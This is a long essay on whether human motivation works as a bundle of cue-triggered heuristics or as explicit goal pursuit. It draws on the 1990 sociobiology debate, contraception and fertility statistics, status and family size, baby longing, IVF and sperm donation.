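# Human Behaviour in New Environments as Evidence on Whether Motivation Is a Bundle of Heuristics or the Pursuit of Goals

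## What heuristic-bundle and goal-pursuit models predict in new environments

There are two broad accounts of motivation, meaning whatever leads a person or an animal to do one thing rather than another. In the first, motivation is a heuristic bundle, a set of separate dispositions that are each triggered by their own cues, with no single represented goal behind them. In the second, it is explicit goal pursuit, which means choosing actions by representing an outcome and working out what would bring it about. Biologists and psychologists have argued over versions of this question for decades, and some AI researchers now ask it about trained systems. Humans are a useful case because they live among things their ancestors never encountered, such as contraceptives, engineered food and refined drugs, and because they also work for years towards goals that did not exist a few generations ago.

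No simple heuristic-bundle or goal-pursuit model explains all three habits of a woman who is on the pill, eats more sweets than she means to, and is eight years into training as a surgeon. If natural selection had given her the goal of having descendants, taking the pill would make no sense, and spending fertile years on training would make little sense. If she is a bundle of evolved responses to ancestral cues, the sweets and sex without conception are easy to explain. The pill is harder to explain, since no ancestral cue triggers taking a tablet every morning to prevent pregnancy. Such responses don't explain a decade of examinations either. If she is a planner, the pill and the training make sense, but the sweets are puzzling, at least on days when she has resolved not to eat them.

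### Two ways of choosing an action

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at a red dot when it sees one. Its mother has such a dot on her beak, and when the chick pecks it, she brings up food. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, describe this as a pair of simple programs and remark that an engineer could presumably build a silicon robot that ran the same ones. The chick's program doesn't need to represent food, because the sight of the dot is enough to trigger the peck.

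A heuristic bundle is a great many dispositions of this sort, some inborn and some learned. Suppose it holds a strength H(c, a) for each cue c and action a, and the agent does whatever has the greatest strength given the cues in front of it. A goal pursuer in situation s does a different calculation. It picks the action a with the highest value of

sum over outcomes o of P(o | s, a) × V(o)

where P is its own estimate of how likely the action is to lead to the outcome, and V is how much it values that outcome now.

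H contains no outcomes, but selection or reward raised H(c, a) when doing a in the presence of c had tended to turn out well. So in surroundings like the ones that set the strengths, the action with the highest H is usually also the action with the highest expected value. A forager who walks to the fig tree at dawn may be following a habit or carrying out a plan, and would take the same route either way. To tell the models apart, we need a change in something that enters only one of the two calculations.

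### Where the predictions part

The simplest kind of new environment keeps a cue but removes what it used to indicate. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) discusses unrelated boys and girls on Israeli kibbutzim who grew up together from infancy in small, intimate groups and later showed a lack of sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is an incest-avoidance mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a cue of kinship. This cue was reliable among ancestral foragers, because the children one grew up with at such close quarters were mostly siblings. On the kibbutz, children had the same close contact with non-relatives, and the lack of sexual interest developed anyway.

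A split of this kind is only limited evidence for heuristics, however, because a goal pursuer whose beliefs, P, are out of date makes the same mistake. Someone who believes a contaminated well is clean will drink from it, and an observer can't tell from the resulting illness whether habit or planning led to the drink.

The case is informative when the person knows that the cue and the outcome have separated. A goal pursuer who learns this will revise P and change their behaviour without needing a painful experience first, whereas a disposition does not respond to that knowledge, so the behaviour continues. The kibbutz children presumably knew who their parents were, and if so, knowing it did not restore the attraction. The trainee surgeon certainly knows what sweets do to her health. The goal-pursuit model can still explain why she eats them, because she may simply value the taste more than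 her health. Ruling this out requires some sign that she would rather not eat them, such as money or effort she spends on stopping.

The two models also make different predictions when a familiar route is blocked. A goal pursuer looks for another way to reach the same outcome, including actions it has never tried. A bundle repeats the old response or produces the next strongest response to the cues now present. If our trainee fails to get a place at one hospital, applies abroad, and learns a language to take up a place there, these steps make sense only as means to a goal. A single substitution is weaker evidence of goal pursuit, because a large bundle could well include a disposition to try something different after a failure. The more steps a detour has, and the less each step has been rewarded before, the harder it is to explain by stored response strengths.

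The last change is to lower V until the outcome is worthless. A goal pursuer then stops at once, whereas a habit, a learned response that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value, continues until new experience weakens it. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and it is the one they can run most cleanly in a laboratory.

A person's motivation could combine heuristics with the pursuit of goals. Some accounts expect this mixture, such as shard theory, which treats motivation as a collection of context-triggered influences built up by past rewards. The useful question is then which behaviours come from heuristics and which from goal pursuit, and under what conditions.

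### What selection favoured, what the brain rewards, what a person wants

Much of the confusion in this area comes from people applying the word "goal" to evolution, the brain and the person as though it meant the same thing for all three.

Selection favours designs with high inclusive genetic fitness. This is a measure of how well a genetic design spreads copies of its genes, through its bearer's offspring and through relatives. Relatives count at a discount. As Cosmides and Tooby put the rule, a program for helping kin can spread only if

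cost to self < benefit to the relative × coefficient of relatedness.

Full siblings have a coefficient of relatedness of one half and first cousins one eighth, so for selection to favour help that reduces the giver's fitness by one unit, it must raise a brother's by more than two or a cousin's by more than eight. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, uses the biologist Alan Grafen's wording to define fitness in this sense as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce on average. Because fitness is a property of the design, a person who happens to have six children has not shown that their design is fitter.

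Reward operates in the person now, as a signal that strengthens the behaviour or thought that came before it. A sweet taste produces this signal whether or not she is short of calories. Her desires are distinct from the signal, since she may want chocolate, chocolate that does no harm, or to be free of the craving. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, a popular essay from Read the Sequences, gives the example of the taste bud, a sensor linked to reinforcement circuitry. The taste bud makes the organism want more of what it has just eaten, which in the essay's account leads to a desire for chocolate and then a plan to get some. A drive, meaning an evolved push towards a kind of thing such as food or sex, can therefore set a goal that the person uses ordinary planning to reach. A midnight trip to the shop for chocolate is then goal pursuit that serves an old response to sugar.

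The same separation applies to surgery. Selection cannot have favoured a wish to be a surgeon, because there were no surgeons when human motives evolved. It may have favoured caring what others think, which may be why a trainee finds a teacher's praise rewarding, but the trainee now wants to operate.

People who don't pursue fitness may still pursue other goals. A couple using contraception are not maximising their descendants, but they may be pursuing a house, a career or a quiet life with great persistence and skill. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, make this distinction explicitly, though popular versions of their view tend to omit it. They think some evolved mechanisms probably do work by seeking goals, and they give "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples. But they rule out that any of these mechanisms represents fitness as its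 goal. Evidence that people neglect their fitness therefore counts against one particular goal, but does little to settle whether motivation is a bundle of heuristics or explicit goal pursuit.

### The dispute of 1990

In 1990, the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* published a set of essays on whether human behaviour aims at fitness, or at least tracks it. Several criticised a view that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar had set out two years earlier. Dunbar held that the variety of human social life comes from one "deep structure rule", such as to rear as many offspring to maturity as possible, which produces different behaviour in different circumstances. On this view, fewer than ten human traits would be truly universal.

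Turke, a contributor to the 1990 volume, took a more moderate position. By Symons's account, Turke accepted that behaviour may go "off track" in some novel environments, and attributed the capacity to stay on track to consciousness. In this view, people imagine scenarios using information from many mechanisms that are more specialised, and this ability evolved to deal with the new social conditions that people with culture keep producing. Researchers in this tradition counted offspring. One study Symons discusses compared two groups of Tibetan men, those who shared a wife and those who did not, and concluded that polyandry promotes fitness in certain conditions that some Tibetans have faced.

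The opposing camp held that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly, by retaining mechanisms that produce behaviour in response to information, much as it gives an animal a stomach that then digests food. Tooby and Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers" because they run mechanisms that served fitness in the past, without aiming at fitness itself. If their behaviour still serves fitness, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways those mechanisms rely on.

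A bundle of heuristics can produce flexible behaviour, so the fact that people adjust to their circumstances, often to their benefit, does not by itself count against the heuristic-bundle model. In their 1990 essay, Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata*, which typically starts life as a female and turns male when it becomes the largest in its group. This change helps the fish reproduce, but it requires only a conditional rule about size, with no representation of offspring.

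Symons makes a similar point with trucks. People step out of the way of oncoming trucks, and those who do probably leave more children than those who do not, but counting the children would teach us nothing about human vision or movement. The eyes and reflexes involved evolved long before trucks existed. Adaptive behaviour in a new environment is therefore weak evidence for a fitness-seeking mechanism, because mechanisms that evolved in older environments can produce it too.

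Alexander's *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, in the same volume, defends the study of adaptive behaviour in a version that is harder to dismiss than Dunbar's. Alexander argues that the goals people seek may be several steps removed from reproduction, and he does not claim that they want to reproduce. They may seek status, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with access to the resources of reproduction, and they may heatedly deny that reproduction is involved. Alexander also argues that the environment which shaped the human mind was mainly other people, and that it has changed less since the Pleistocene than many suppose. He adds that underlying mechanisms are mostly hidden, so researchers have to start from behaviour and infer them.

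The two camps are closer than their tone suggests. Symons quotes his own earlier description of the human organism as "an active assessor and planner", with consciousness reserved mostly for what is rare, difficult or in the future, while everyday matters become habit. In both his account and Alexander's, people plan towards proxies. A proxy is something that was correlated with a target when a mechanism was shaped, and that the mechanism responds to instead of the target. The two still disagree about whether anything redirects behaviour towards reproduction once the proxy is no longer correlated with it.

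Symons has the better evidence on this point. People in industrial societies can see couples of ordinary means with very large families, so they know they could have far more children than they do, but few choose to. This case tests what people do when they know that a cue and an outcome have separated, and they do not return to behaviour that increases their fitness. The evidence does not refute Alexander's point about method or rule out the possibility that status-seeking still leads to children in some societies.

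Cosmides and Tooby combined the view that organisms execute adaptations with the claim that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, and this second claim has held up less well. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, object that experimental evidence often favours general processes instead, and that many human genes have been under recent selection. But the first claim does not depend on the second. An animal with a few drives and one powerful learning system would still execute adaptations, and would still have no aim of spreading its genes. The wider debate continued after 1990. Brown and Richerson (2014), in *Applying evolutionary theory to human behaviour*, describe three surviving schools (human behavioural ecology, evolutionary psychology and cultural evolution) and compare them on topics including maladaptive behaviour.

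### Could there be a general fitness maximiser?

Symons denied that people are general fitness maximisers and, following Cosmides and Tooby, held that no such thing can exist. A rule like "maximise your offspring" names a result but gives no way of achieving it. Symons, borrowing an analogy from Turke, compares it to a chess program whose only rule is "win".

The argument behind the analogy concerns the information an animal needs to follow the rule for helping kin. It has to find out who its relatives are, how closely related each one is, what it would lose by helping and what the relative would gain. It cannot perceive relatedness directly, so it has to rely on cues that went with kinship in its species' past, such as sharing a nest or looking alike, and these cues differ between species. Cosmides and Tooby argue that where mistakes do serious harm, an animal with the relevant procedures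 already in place would outcompete one that had to learn everything by trial and error, even if such learning is possible in principle. In 1992 they concluded that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

Real chess programs support half of this. A program containing only "win" would do nothing. A working program also has the rules for legal moves, a search procedure that tries out moves and replies, and a way to score the positions where the search stops. It needs the scores because it cannot search to the end of the game. A typical position offers around 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side produce about 1.5 million lines of play (35 to the fourth power), and games last far longer than that. For decades programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving set values to features such as a rook or a sheltered king,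 and these rules are heuristics in the ordinary sense.

Yet such a chess program does represent winning. Checkmate has the top score, and the program will sacrifice its queen, against everything its other scores recommend, if its search finds a forced mate. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) did without hand-written scores and learned to estimate its chances of winning from the rules and the results of games against itself. So a system can have both a final goal and many subsidiary mechanisms, and the goal can govern those mechanisms. The analogy shows that a goal is not enough by itself, but it does not rule one out.

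Fitness is a poor candidate for a goal because an animal cannot tell when it has achieved it. A chess program can recognise checkmate and play millions of games, but the fitness of a design shows up over generations and across all its bearers, so no ancestor could check it. Selection would therefore have had great difficulty producing an animal that pursued fitness as a goal.

A modern reader of evolutionary theory could still adopt the goal deliberately and plan for it, however badly, and couples who set out to have very large families are pursuing something fairly close to it. The impossibility argument is persuasive against an inborn, all-purpose rule, but it is much weaker against goals that people acquire during their lives. It has hardly any force against goals whose achievement anyone can see, such as a full store of grain or a surgical post.

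### New environments as natural experiments

In the environment that shaped a mechanism, the cue it responds to occurs together with the benefit it provided, so observing people there often doesn't show which of the two they are pursuing. Symons proposed studying people in evolutionarily novel environments, which he regarded as a series of natural experiments on human nature. He thought the sugar, salt and fat of fast food might reveal more about the adaptations behind appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, though he would use both as evidence.

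He defines an environment as novel for a species if at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside its long-term range. A modern city is novel in its food and crowds but not in its gravity, so researchers have to ask whether it is novel for each mechanism separately. One of his examples comes from Symons, who suggested that people form a standard of attractiveness by unconsciously averaging the faces they see. If so, the mechanism evolved among a much narrower range of faces than a child in an industrial society sees, and it is unclear how it responds to the wider range. He recommends studying city-dwellers alongside people such as the Yanomamö of the Amazon, who grow up with a more traditional range of faces.

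These experiments lack the controls of a laboratory. Contraception arrived alongside other changes, and people were not randomly assigned to it. A new environment can also affect how a mechanism develops. Symons reports Margie Profet's hypothesis that pregnancy sickness protects the embryo by making the mother avoid foods that smell or taste of toxins. A few cultures reportedly lack pregnancy sickness, and virtually all of them live on maize, a recent food in evolutionary terms. Maize may prevent the sickness from developing by causing a shortage of the vitamin niacin. If that is right, the women lack the response because the mechanism never formed properly, not because they overrode it or because the cue was absent.

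Symons cautions that a new environment need not produce maladaptive behaviour, a point that enthusiasts for the idea often omit. He cites Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, because there are so many more of them than before. Cofnas similarly objects that some authors count a case as evolutionary mismatch only when the old trait does harm in the new environment, even though they agree that it may also have no effect or be beneficial. Cofnas wants a more neutral definition.

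Harm is a poor guide to whether heuristics or goals produced a behaviour. A response that follows its cue is evidence for a heuristic bundle, even when it happens to turn out well. Evidence for goal pursuit comes from plans that follow the outcome a person wanted, including plans that leave the person childless. Looking only at harmful cases would therefore make heuristics seem to misfire everywhere, while looking only at successes would make people seem to pursue fitness.

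## Contraception, small families and the wish for children

Before reliable contraception, sex regularly led to pregnancy, and pregnancy to an infant who needed care. An animal that wanted sex and grew attached to its infants would have had descendants without ever wanting any. An animal that wanted children and had sex to get them would have had about as many, so nobody could have told the two apart by counting births. Contraception changes this, because people can now have sex and decide separately whether to conceive.

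How people use contraception depends on what they want. Someone whose goal was reproductive fitness, and who understood the pill, would use it only when delaying a birth led to more surviving descendants, for example to space births. Someone with a sex drive and a fondness for infants, but no ability to plan, would keep having sex and have no reason to take the pill, so births would continue as before. A planner with other goals would use contraception until she wanted a child, then stop, and start again once she had enough children.

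The usual evolutionary explanation relies on the sex drive and fondness for infants. Econlib (2010), an economics website, quotes Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*, in which people love sex and then "love the consequences that materialize nine months later", without necessarily looking forward to them. In Wright's view, the design faltered only when contraceptive technology arrived. This explains why people still want sex that can't lead to a child, but not why they use contraception, which takes another motive and some foresight.

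Econlib also carries the objection that this emphasis on technology is excessive, because people could have sex without reproducing as soon as they learned that sex causes pregnancy. That is true, but the older methods were harder to use, because withdrawal and abstinence require self-control at the moment of desire, whereas a woman can take a contraceptive pill at breakfast.

### Birth rates and contraceptive use

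At current rates, women worldwide will have an average of 2.25 children each, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration, and the world as a whole needs slightly more because more children die young in some countries. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026) reports that, by the UN's count, 131 of 237 countries and areas are below 2.1, and that they have about 68% of the world's population.

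Newer figures are lower still. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports a record low of 1.6 for the country. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world as a whole probably fell below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026).

N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* (2025) gives the UN's estimate that nearly 78% of women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2024 used a modern method of contraception. People sometimes misquote this figure as a share of all women. Focus 2030's *The access to contraception around the world* puts the number of users in 2022 at 874 million, a little under half of the world's 1.9 billion women of childbearing age.

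Low birth rates are imperfect evidence of what people want, because some people who have no children never found a partner or could not conceive. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that in Japan 39.9% of men born in 1971–1975 were childless, compared with 14.3% of those born in 1943–1947. Among women, the share rose from 11.6% to 27.6%. It is unlikely that all the childless men chose not to have children.

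Money does not seem to be the only obstacle either. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, and the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* calls the country a control group for the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them, which is too strong because nobody knows what the rate would have been without the incentives. Still, a prosperous population pursuing fitness would be very unlikely to average fewer than one child per woman.

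Better evidence comes from how family sizes are spread around the average. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, used a survey that has followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979. They compared respondents' numbers of surviving children with a Poisson distribution, the spread expected if births happened by chance, independently and at the same rate for everyone. With an average of two children, about 14% of people would then be childless and about 27% would have exactly two. Among white respondents, two-child families were roughly twice as common as the model predicted, while one-child families and childless people were rarer than predicted.

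Stulp and colleagues doubt that the Poisson model is a good baseline, but they think the pattern strongly suggests a norm. We would expect this pattern if couples decided on two children and then stopped. Neither a sex drive with occasional accidents nor an attempt to have as many descendants as possible would produce so many families of the same size.

### Status, income and number of children

In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) argued that the rich and successful have the smallest families in modern urban societies. They should have the largest if people used good fortune to have more descendants. Vining reviewed evidence on wealth, success and measured aptitudes, and found that fertility fell as these rose, except in the generations who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had drawn most of their supporting examples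 from those generations. In the paper's subtitle, Vining called the inverse relation the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection.

*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) found that status did not predict the number of children in a representative sample of men in Quebec. Status did predict what Pérusse called potential fertility, which he estimated from how often the men had sex, and explained as much as 62% of its variance. Pérusse concluded that status would still bring men more children without contraception and monogamy.

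Potential fertility is an estimate of how many pregnancies a man's sex life would lead to if nobody prevented them. The logic of such an estimate is simple. If one act has a probability p of leading to conception, then n acts with the same woman have a probability of

1 − (1 − p)^n

of leading to at least one conception, and adding this up over all his partners gives an expected total. Suppose p is 0.03. A man who has sex a hundred times with one woman then has an expected total of 0.95, while a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women has 2.6. On a measure like this, the number of partners matters more than the amount of sex.

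The 62% figure warrants caution. It is the highest Pérusse gives, not the strength of the relation for men in general. The men reported their own sex lives, and if men of high status exaggerate more, the relation will look stronger than it is. The estimate also assumes that people would behave the same way without contraception, but many women who agree to casual sex today might refuse if it carried a serious risk of pregnancy. Finally, not every conception would lead to a surviving child.

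Even with those caveats, the result suggests that high-status men have more of the sex that would once have led to children, but that they and their partners use contraception. The extra sex has not given these men more children, although they all know that it could if they stopped using contraception.

Later researchers found that Vining had overstated the problem for men. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, point out that some of the studies supporting Vining counted people's children before they had finished having them, and did not separate wealth from education, which delays parenthood. They used a survey of everyone born in Britain in one week of March 1958 and counted the children each person had by age 46. Men with higher incomes had more children (standardised slope 0.10), while women with higher incomes had fewer (−0.18).

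The result for women may partly reflect the effect of children on income, since mothers often cut their working hours. For men, a slope of 0.10 means income accounted for about 1% of the variation in number of children. Across three industrial societies, the average slope was 0.13, compared with 0.24 in historical European and European-descended farming populations and 0.63 in two Kenyan societies where men could have several wives.

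How income affected the number of children men had matters more here than the size of the effect. Richer men were much less likely to be childless or never to have married. But among men who had at least one child, income had no significant effect on how many they had. A father pursuing fitness would spend some of his extra money on having more children, and these fathers apparently didn't. The pattern fits men wanting status and a partner, and women preferring partners with money, without anyone aiming to have many descendants.

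Other data are mixed. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that men in the lowest category of tested ability had 0.58 fewer children than men of average ability, while those in the highest had 0.14 more, the reverse of Vining's relation. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found Vining's pattern among Chilean women, who had fewer children the higher their social position. Surveys may also undercount men's children. In the American survey, women reported 8% more births than men, and Stulp and colleagues suspect that men leave out children from earlier relationships or don't know about them.

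Vining's inverse relation is therefore not a general law. But the studies that correct it have not shown that prosperous people in industrial societies have anywhere near as many descendants as their resources would allow.

### Fewer children with more for each

Perhaps small families are good for fitness after all. Parents have limited time, food and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. Mace observes in *When not to have another baby* that biologists' hypothetical "Darwinian demon", which reproduces at the maximum rate, would not succeed in the real world. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of such a trade-off across three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a population with natural fertility and high mortality. A woman there could have more births without having correspondingly more descendants.

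Several theorists extended the argument to modern societies, asking whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists Boone and Kessler, Hill and Reeve, Mace and Rogers among them. Parents who have two children can educate them well and leave each a larger inheritance. If that advantage passes down the generations, they might eventually have more descendants than neighbours who had six.

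Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in Sweden in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They identified the parents of 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and followed all of those people's registered descendants to the end of 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

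The data supported the first half of the argument. Cohort members from families of one or two children did a third of a standard deviation better at school than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off. Some of the advantage reached the parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren, but it weakened with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

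The second half failed. To estimate fitness, the researchers gave each living descendant a number of expected future children, based on the descendant's age, sex and existing children and on Swedish birth and death rates in 2009. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member and added up the results:

estimated fitness = sum over descendants of (relatedness × expected future children).

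A grandchild with a relatedness of one quarter who could expect 1.8 children would add 0.45. This total rose in a nearly straight line across the whole range of family sizes, for rich and poor families alike. If small families increased fitness, it should have peaked at a moderate number of children and then fallen. The number of children a person had correlated at 0.84 with their estimated fitness. The number that would have maximized fitness was far above the number people actually had.

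This is an observational study of one cohort, in a country whose welfare state protects the children of large families. Couples who had many children may also have been healthier than those who had few, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. The fitness measure counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out help to nieces and cousins. By the third generation, the effect of family size on education had fallen to 0.3% of the variation, so descendants of small families have little inherited advantage left that could help them in a later century, during a famine for example.

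Goodman and colleagues see more promise in a proposal by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. Kaplan argues that selection favoured people who sought wealth and status and weighed these against the number of children they had, because status used to predict whether those children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, almost all children survive, and there is almost no limit to what parents can usefully spend on schooling. Parents still invest in status, even though it no longer predicts how many descendants they will have.

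Kaplan's proposal fits the Swedish results well, and it also allows for a great deal of planning. Parents who move house to be near a good school are pursuing the goal of their child's success.

### The growth of the human population

The writer Jacob Cannell gives a different reply in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, part of a dispute about what human evolution implies for AI. He argues that if people no longer acted in ways that spread their genes, the species should be doing badly, and it isn't. He measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of human genes, and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical species of great ape. He adds that some people do seem to aim at something like fitness, such as noble families preoccupied with bloodlines.

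The population figures are correct. The United Nations (2024) projects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026). On either projection, there will be far more humans than there have ever been gorillas.

Commenters on the essay object to the measure because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. One commenter imagines a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, though each copy slightly lowers reproduction throughout the species. Gene B slightly lowers its carriers' reproduction and raises everyone else's. Gene A will spread through the whole population even if this shrinks the species, and gene B will disappear even though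 it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, which is true to some degree, but the commenters reply that selection within a species is much stronger.

The commenters have the stronger argument, and the number of humans matters even less to the question of motivation than they suggest. The population grew because improvements in medicine, sanitation and food supply meant that far fewer children died. People working on those improvements wanted their children to live, and perhaps also wanted to make money from products such as soap. A large population is compatible with almost any account of what its members were trying to do. As one commenter says, people fail to maximise the frequency of their genes given the opportunities they have, often know it, and go ahead anyway.

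Cannell's example of the nobility shows that some people care about descendants, but an earl who wants a son to inherit the estate might not want many sons.

If some people have more children because they want them more, and that wish is partly heritable, later generations will contain more such people. Selection may therefore be strengthening the wish for children now that sex alone no longer ensures them. But this would still be selection for another drive, and most people alive today grew up long before it could have had much effect.

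### Wanting a child

Many people want a baby, sometimes badly, and anyone who says that evolution gave humans a desire for sex and left the rest to chance has to explain why. Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues (2012), in *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation*, analysed surveys from Finland, where fertility is low, and found that both men and women could recall intensely wanting a child, if only on one or a few occasions. Women were more likely than men to have felt this longing at all, and to have felt it often.

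In *Baby Fever*, the economist Bryan Caplan cites a survey of 1,560 Finns. Fewer than half of the men in their twenties had felt a strong wish for their own child, compared with more than two-thirds of the women. Among people in their thirties, 14% of women and 30% of men said they had never felt it.

Gary and Sandra Brase, a married couple at Kansas State University, became interested in baby fever after their second child, when Sandra noticed a change in her own wish for more. Their paper *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* reports studies of 337 undergraduates and 853 people recruited online. It sets out three explanations of baby fever. The first is that people want babies because society teaches them that they should. The second is that the wish is a by-product of the urge to look after any infant they see. The third is that the wish is an evolved signal from one part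 of the mind to the others that this may be a good time to have a child.

Kansas State University's *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011) reports that women said they wanted a child more often than they wanted sex, while men said the reverse. Three things predicted how much a person wanted a baby. Pleasant contact, such as cuddling a baby or looking at baby clothes, went with a stronger wish. Crying, tantrums and nappies went with a weaker one, as did trade-offs with education, career, money and social life. Gary Brase thought there was little support for either gender roles or misplaced nurturance as the main cause.

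Brase also told Live Science that women feel the wish less often as they get older and as they have children, while men tend to feel it more often. This is compatible with the Finnish figures, in which the share of women who have felt the wish is higher in their thirties than in their twenties. The Brases asked how often people felt the wish, but the Finns were asked whether they had ever felt it, and that share can hardly fall with age.

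These findings give some support to both models. A wish for a child that grows when someone holds a baby looks like a response to a cue, and one that shrinks when she thinks about her career looks like part of a plan. But the direction of cause is unclear, because people who already want a baby probably spend more time looking at baby shoes in shop windows. McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation* and found that the mechanisms behind fertility decisions were poorly understood. Most studies were correlational, and little experimental work had been done outside rich Western countries. The reviewers call for more experiments, which could, for instance, randomly assign some people to spend time with infants to test whether their wish for a child changed.

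About a third of the men in the Finnish data said they first felt the longing for a child when they were already trying to have one. This fits poorly with a simple account in which the longing comes first and a plan follows. Some of these men may have agreed to a partner's wish and come to share it later. Their decision evidently did not depend on the longing.

If a single goal of reproducing organised all the relevant motives, people who wanted children more should be more attracted to signs of fertility. A team in Britain tested a prediction of this sort by asking 149 heterosexual men and 151 heterosexual women, none of them parents, to rate the attractiveness of faces of different ages. The result is in the paper's title, *Participants reporting greater desire to have children demonstrate weaker preferences for younger adult faces*. People who want a family may look for a partner who seems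 settled, and rating photographs is very different from choosing a spouse. Still, the finding does not support the idea that attraction and the wish for children serve one goal.

The wish for a child also differs from a wish for fitness in that a small family can satisfy it. In the Swedish cohort, each additional child raised estimated fitness by about as much as the one before, up to the largest families. But the wish that the Brases studied fades in women who already have children, and someone who wanted a baby intensely can feel finished after two.

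### Fertility treatment and sperm donation

Many people who cannot conceive want a child strongly enough to undergo in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Treatment involves daily hormone injections for a week or more, repeated scans, a procedure to collect eggs, fertilisation in a laboratory and the transfer of an embryo. Most cycles fail, and many couples try again, sometimes at great expense. Our ancestors met nothing like these steps, and most of them are unpleasant. They make sense only as a means to a child after sex has not led to one, so they are good evidence of goal pursuit.

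The couple wants a child to bring up. Most would prefer one who is genetically theirs, but when that is impossible, some use donated eggs or sperm and others adopt. A woman who carries a baby from a donor's egg goes through pregnancy and birth for a child who has none of her genes. Someone who wants to be a mother might well do this for a stranger's child, but a fitness maximiser would not.

Sperm donation separates the two wishes in the opposite way, because it gives a man genetic children without the experience of raising them. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that people pursue fitness, but only weakly. A large family takes so much money and time that other desires could easily outweigh a weak desire for descendants. Donation takes a few hours, some medical tests and a series of visits to a clinic. A donor's child is as closely related to him as a child he brings up at home.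 A man with two children at home and twenty through donation has eleven times as many children as he would have had without donating, and other people pay to raise the twenty.

Even a slight wish to spread one's genes should therefore lead many men to apply to donate sperm, but few ever do. There are practical reasons for this. Clinics turn many applicants away, and many countries limit the number of families that can use one donor. Some men dislike the idea of being traced eighteen years later by a child they have never met, or expect a wife to object. These reasons would explain why a willing man ends up with ten donor children rather than a thousand, but not why most men have never seriously considered donating.

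The better explanation is that sperm donation offers nothing that human drives respond to. The man has no partner involved and never holds the baby. He knows that the children will exist, but this knowledge apparently does little to motivate most men. In terms of the goal-pursuit model, the man estimates the outcome accurately but does not value it very much.

A few men have gone much further. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. He told the court that he wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive. Men are psychologically capable of fathering hundreds of children by donation, and even of making this their aim, but very few want to.

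### Planning not to conceive

Contraception counts heavily against the idea that people represent fitness as a goal. People who use it know what causes pregnancy and could have more children, but they act to avoid having them. Out-of-date beliefs don't explain this. A couple might limit their family in pursuit of fitness if they wrongly believed that two well-educated children would give them more descendants than six. If so, they should want more children after learning of Goodman and colleagues' Swedish results, but it is hard to imagine a couple giving up contraception for that reason.

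The same behaviour counts against a heuristic bundle that contains no planning. Our trainee surgeon takes a contraceptive pill every morning, including on days when she does not intend to have sex. The pill gives her no pleasure, and if she skips one she will usually feel no different. The benefit is that she does not find herself pregnant several weeks later. Someone who learned only from reward would have very little to learn from here, short of an unwanted pregnancy. She takes the pill because she understands what it does and wants the result.

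After a woman has taken the pill for a year or two, taking it may well become a habit that the sight of her toothbrush sets off. But when she decides to have a child she will stop, probably on a date she has chosen, even if she has taken it for ten years. This is close to a natural version of outcome devaluation, because avoiding pregnancy has lost its value to her and she stops taking the pill without having to learn from any bad experience. If she starts again after a second child, she is again responding to the value of the outcome. The large number of two-child families in the American data suggests that many couples do much the same.

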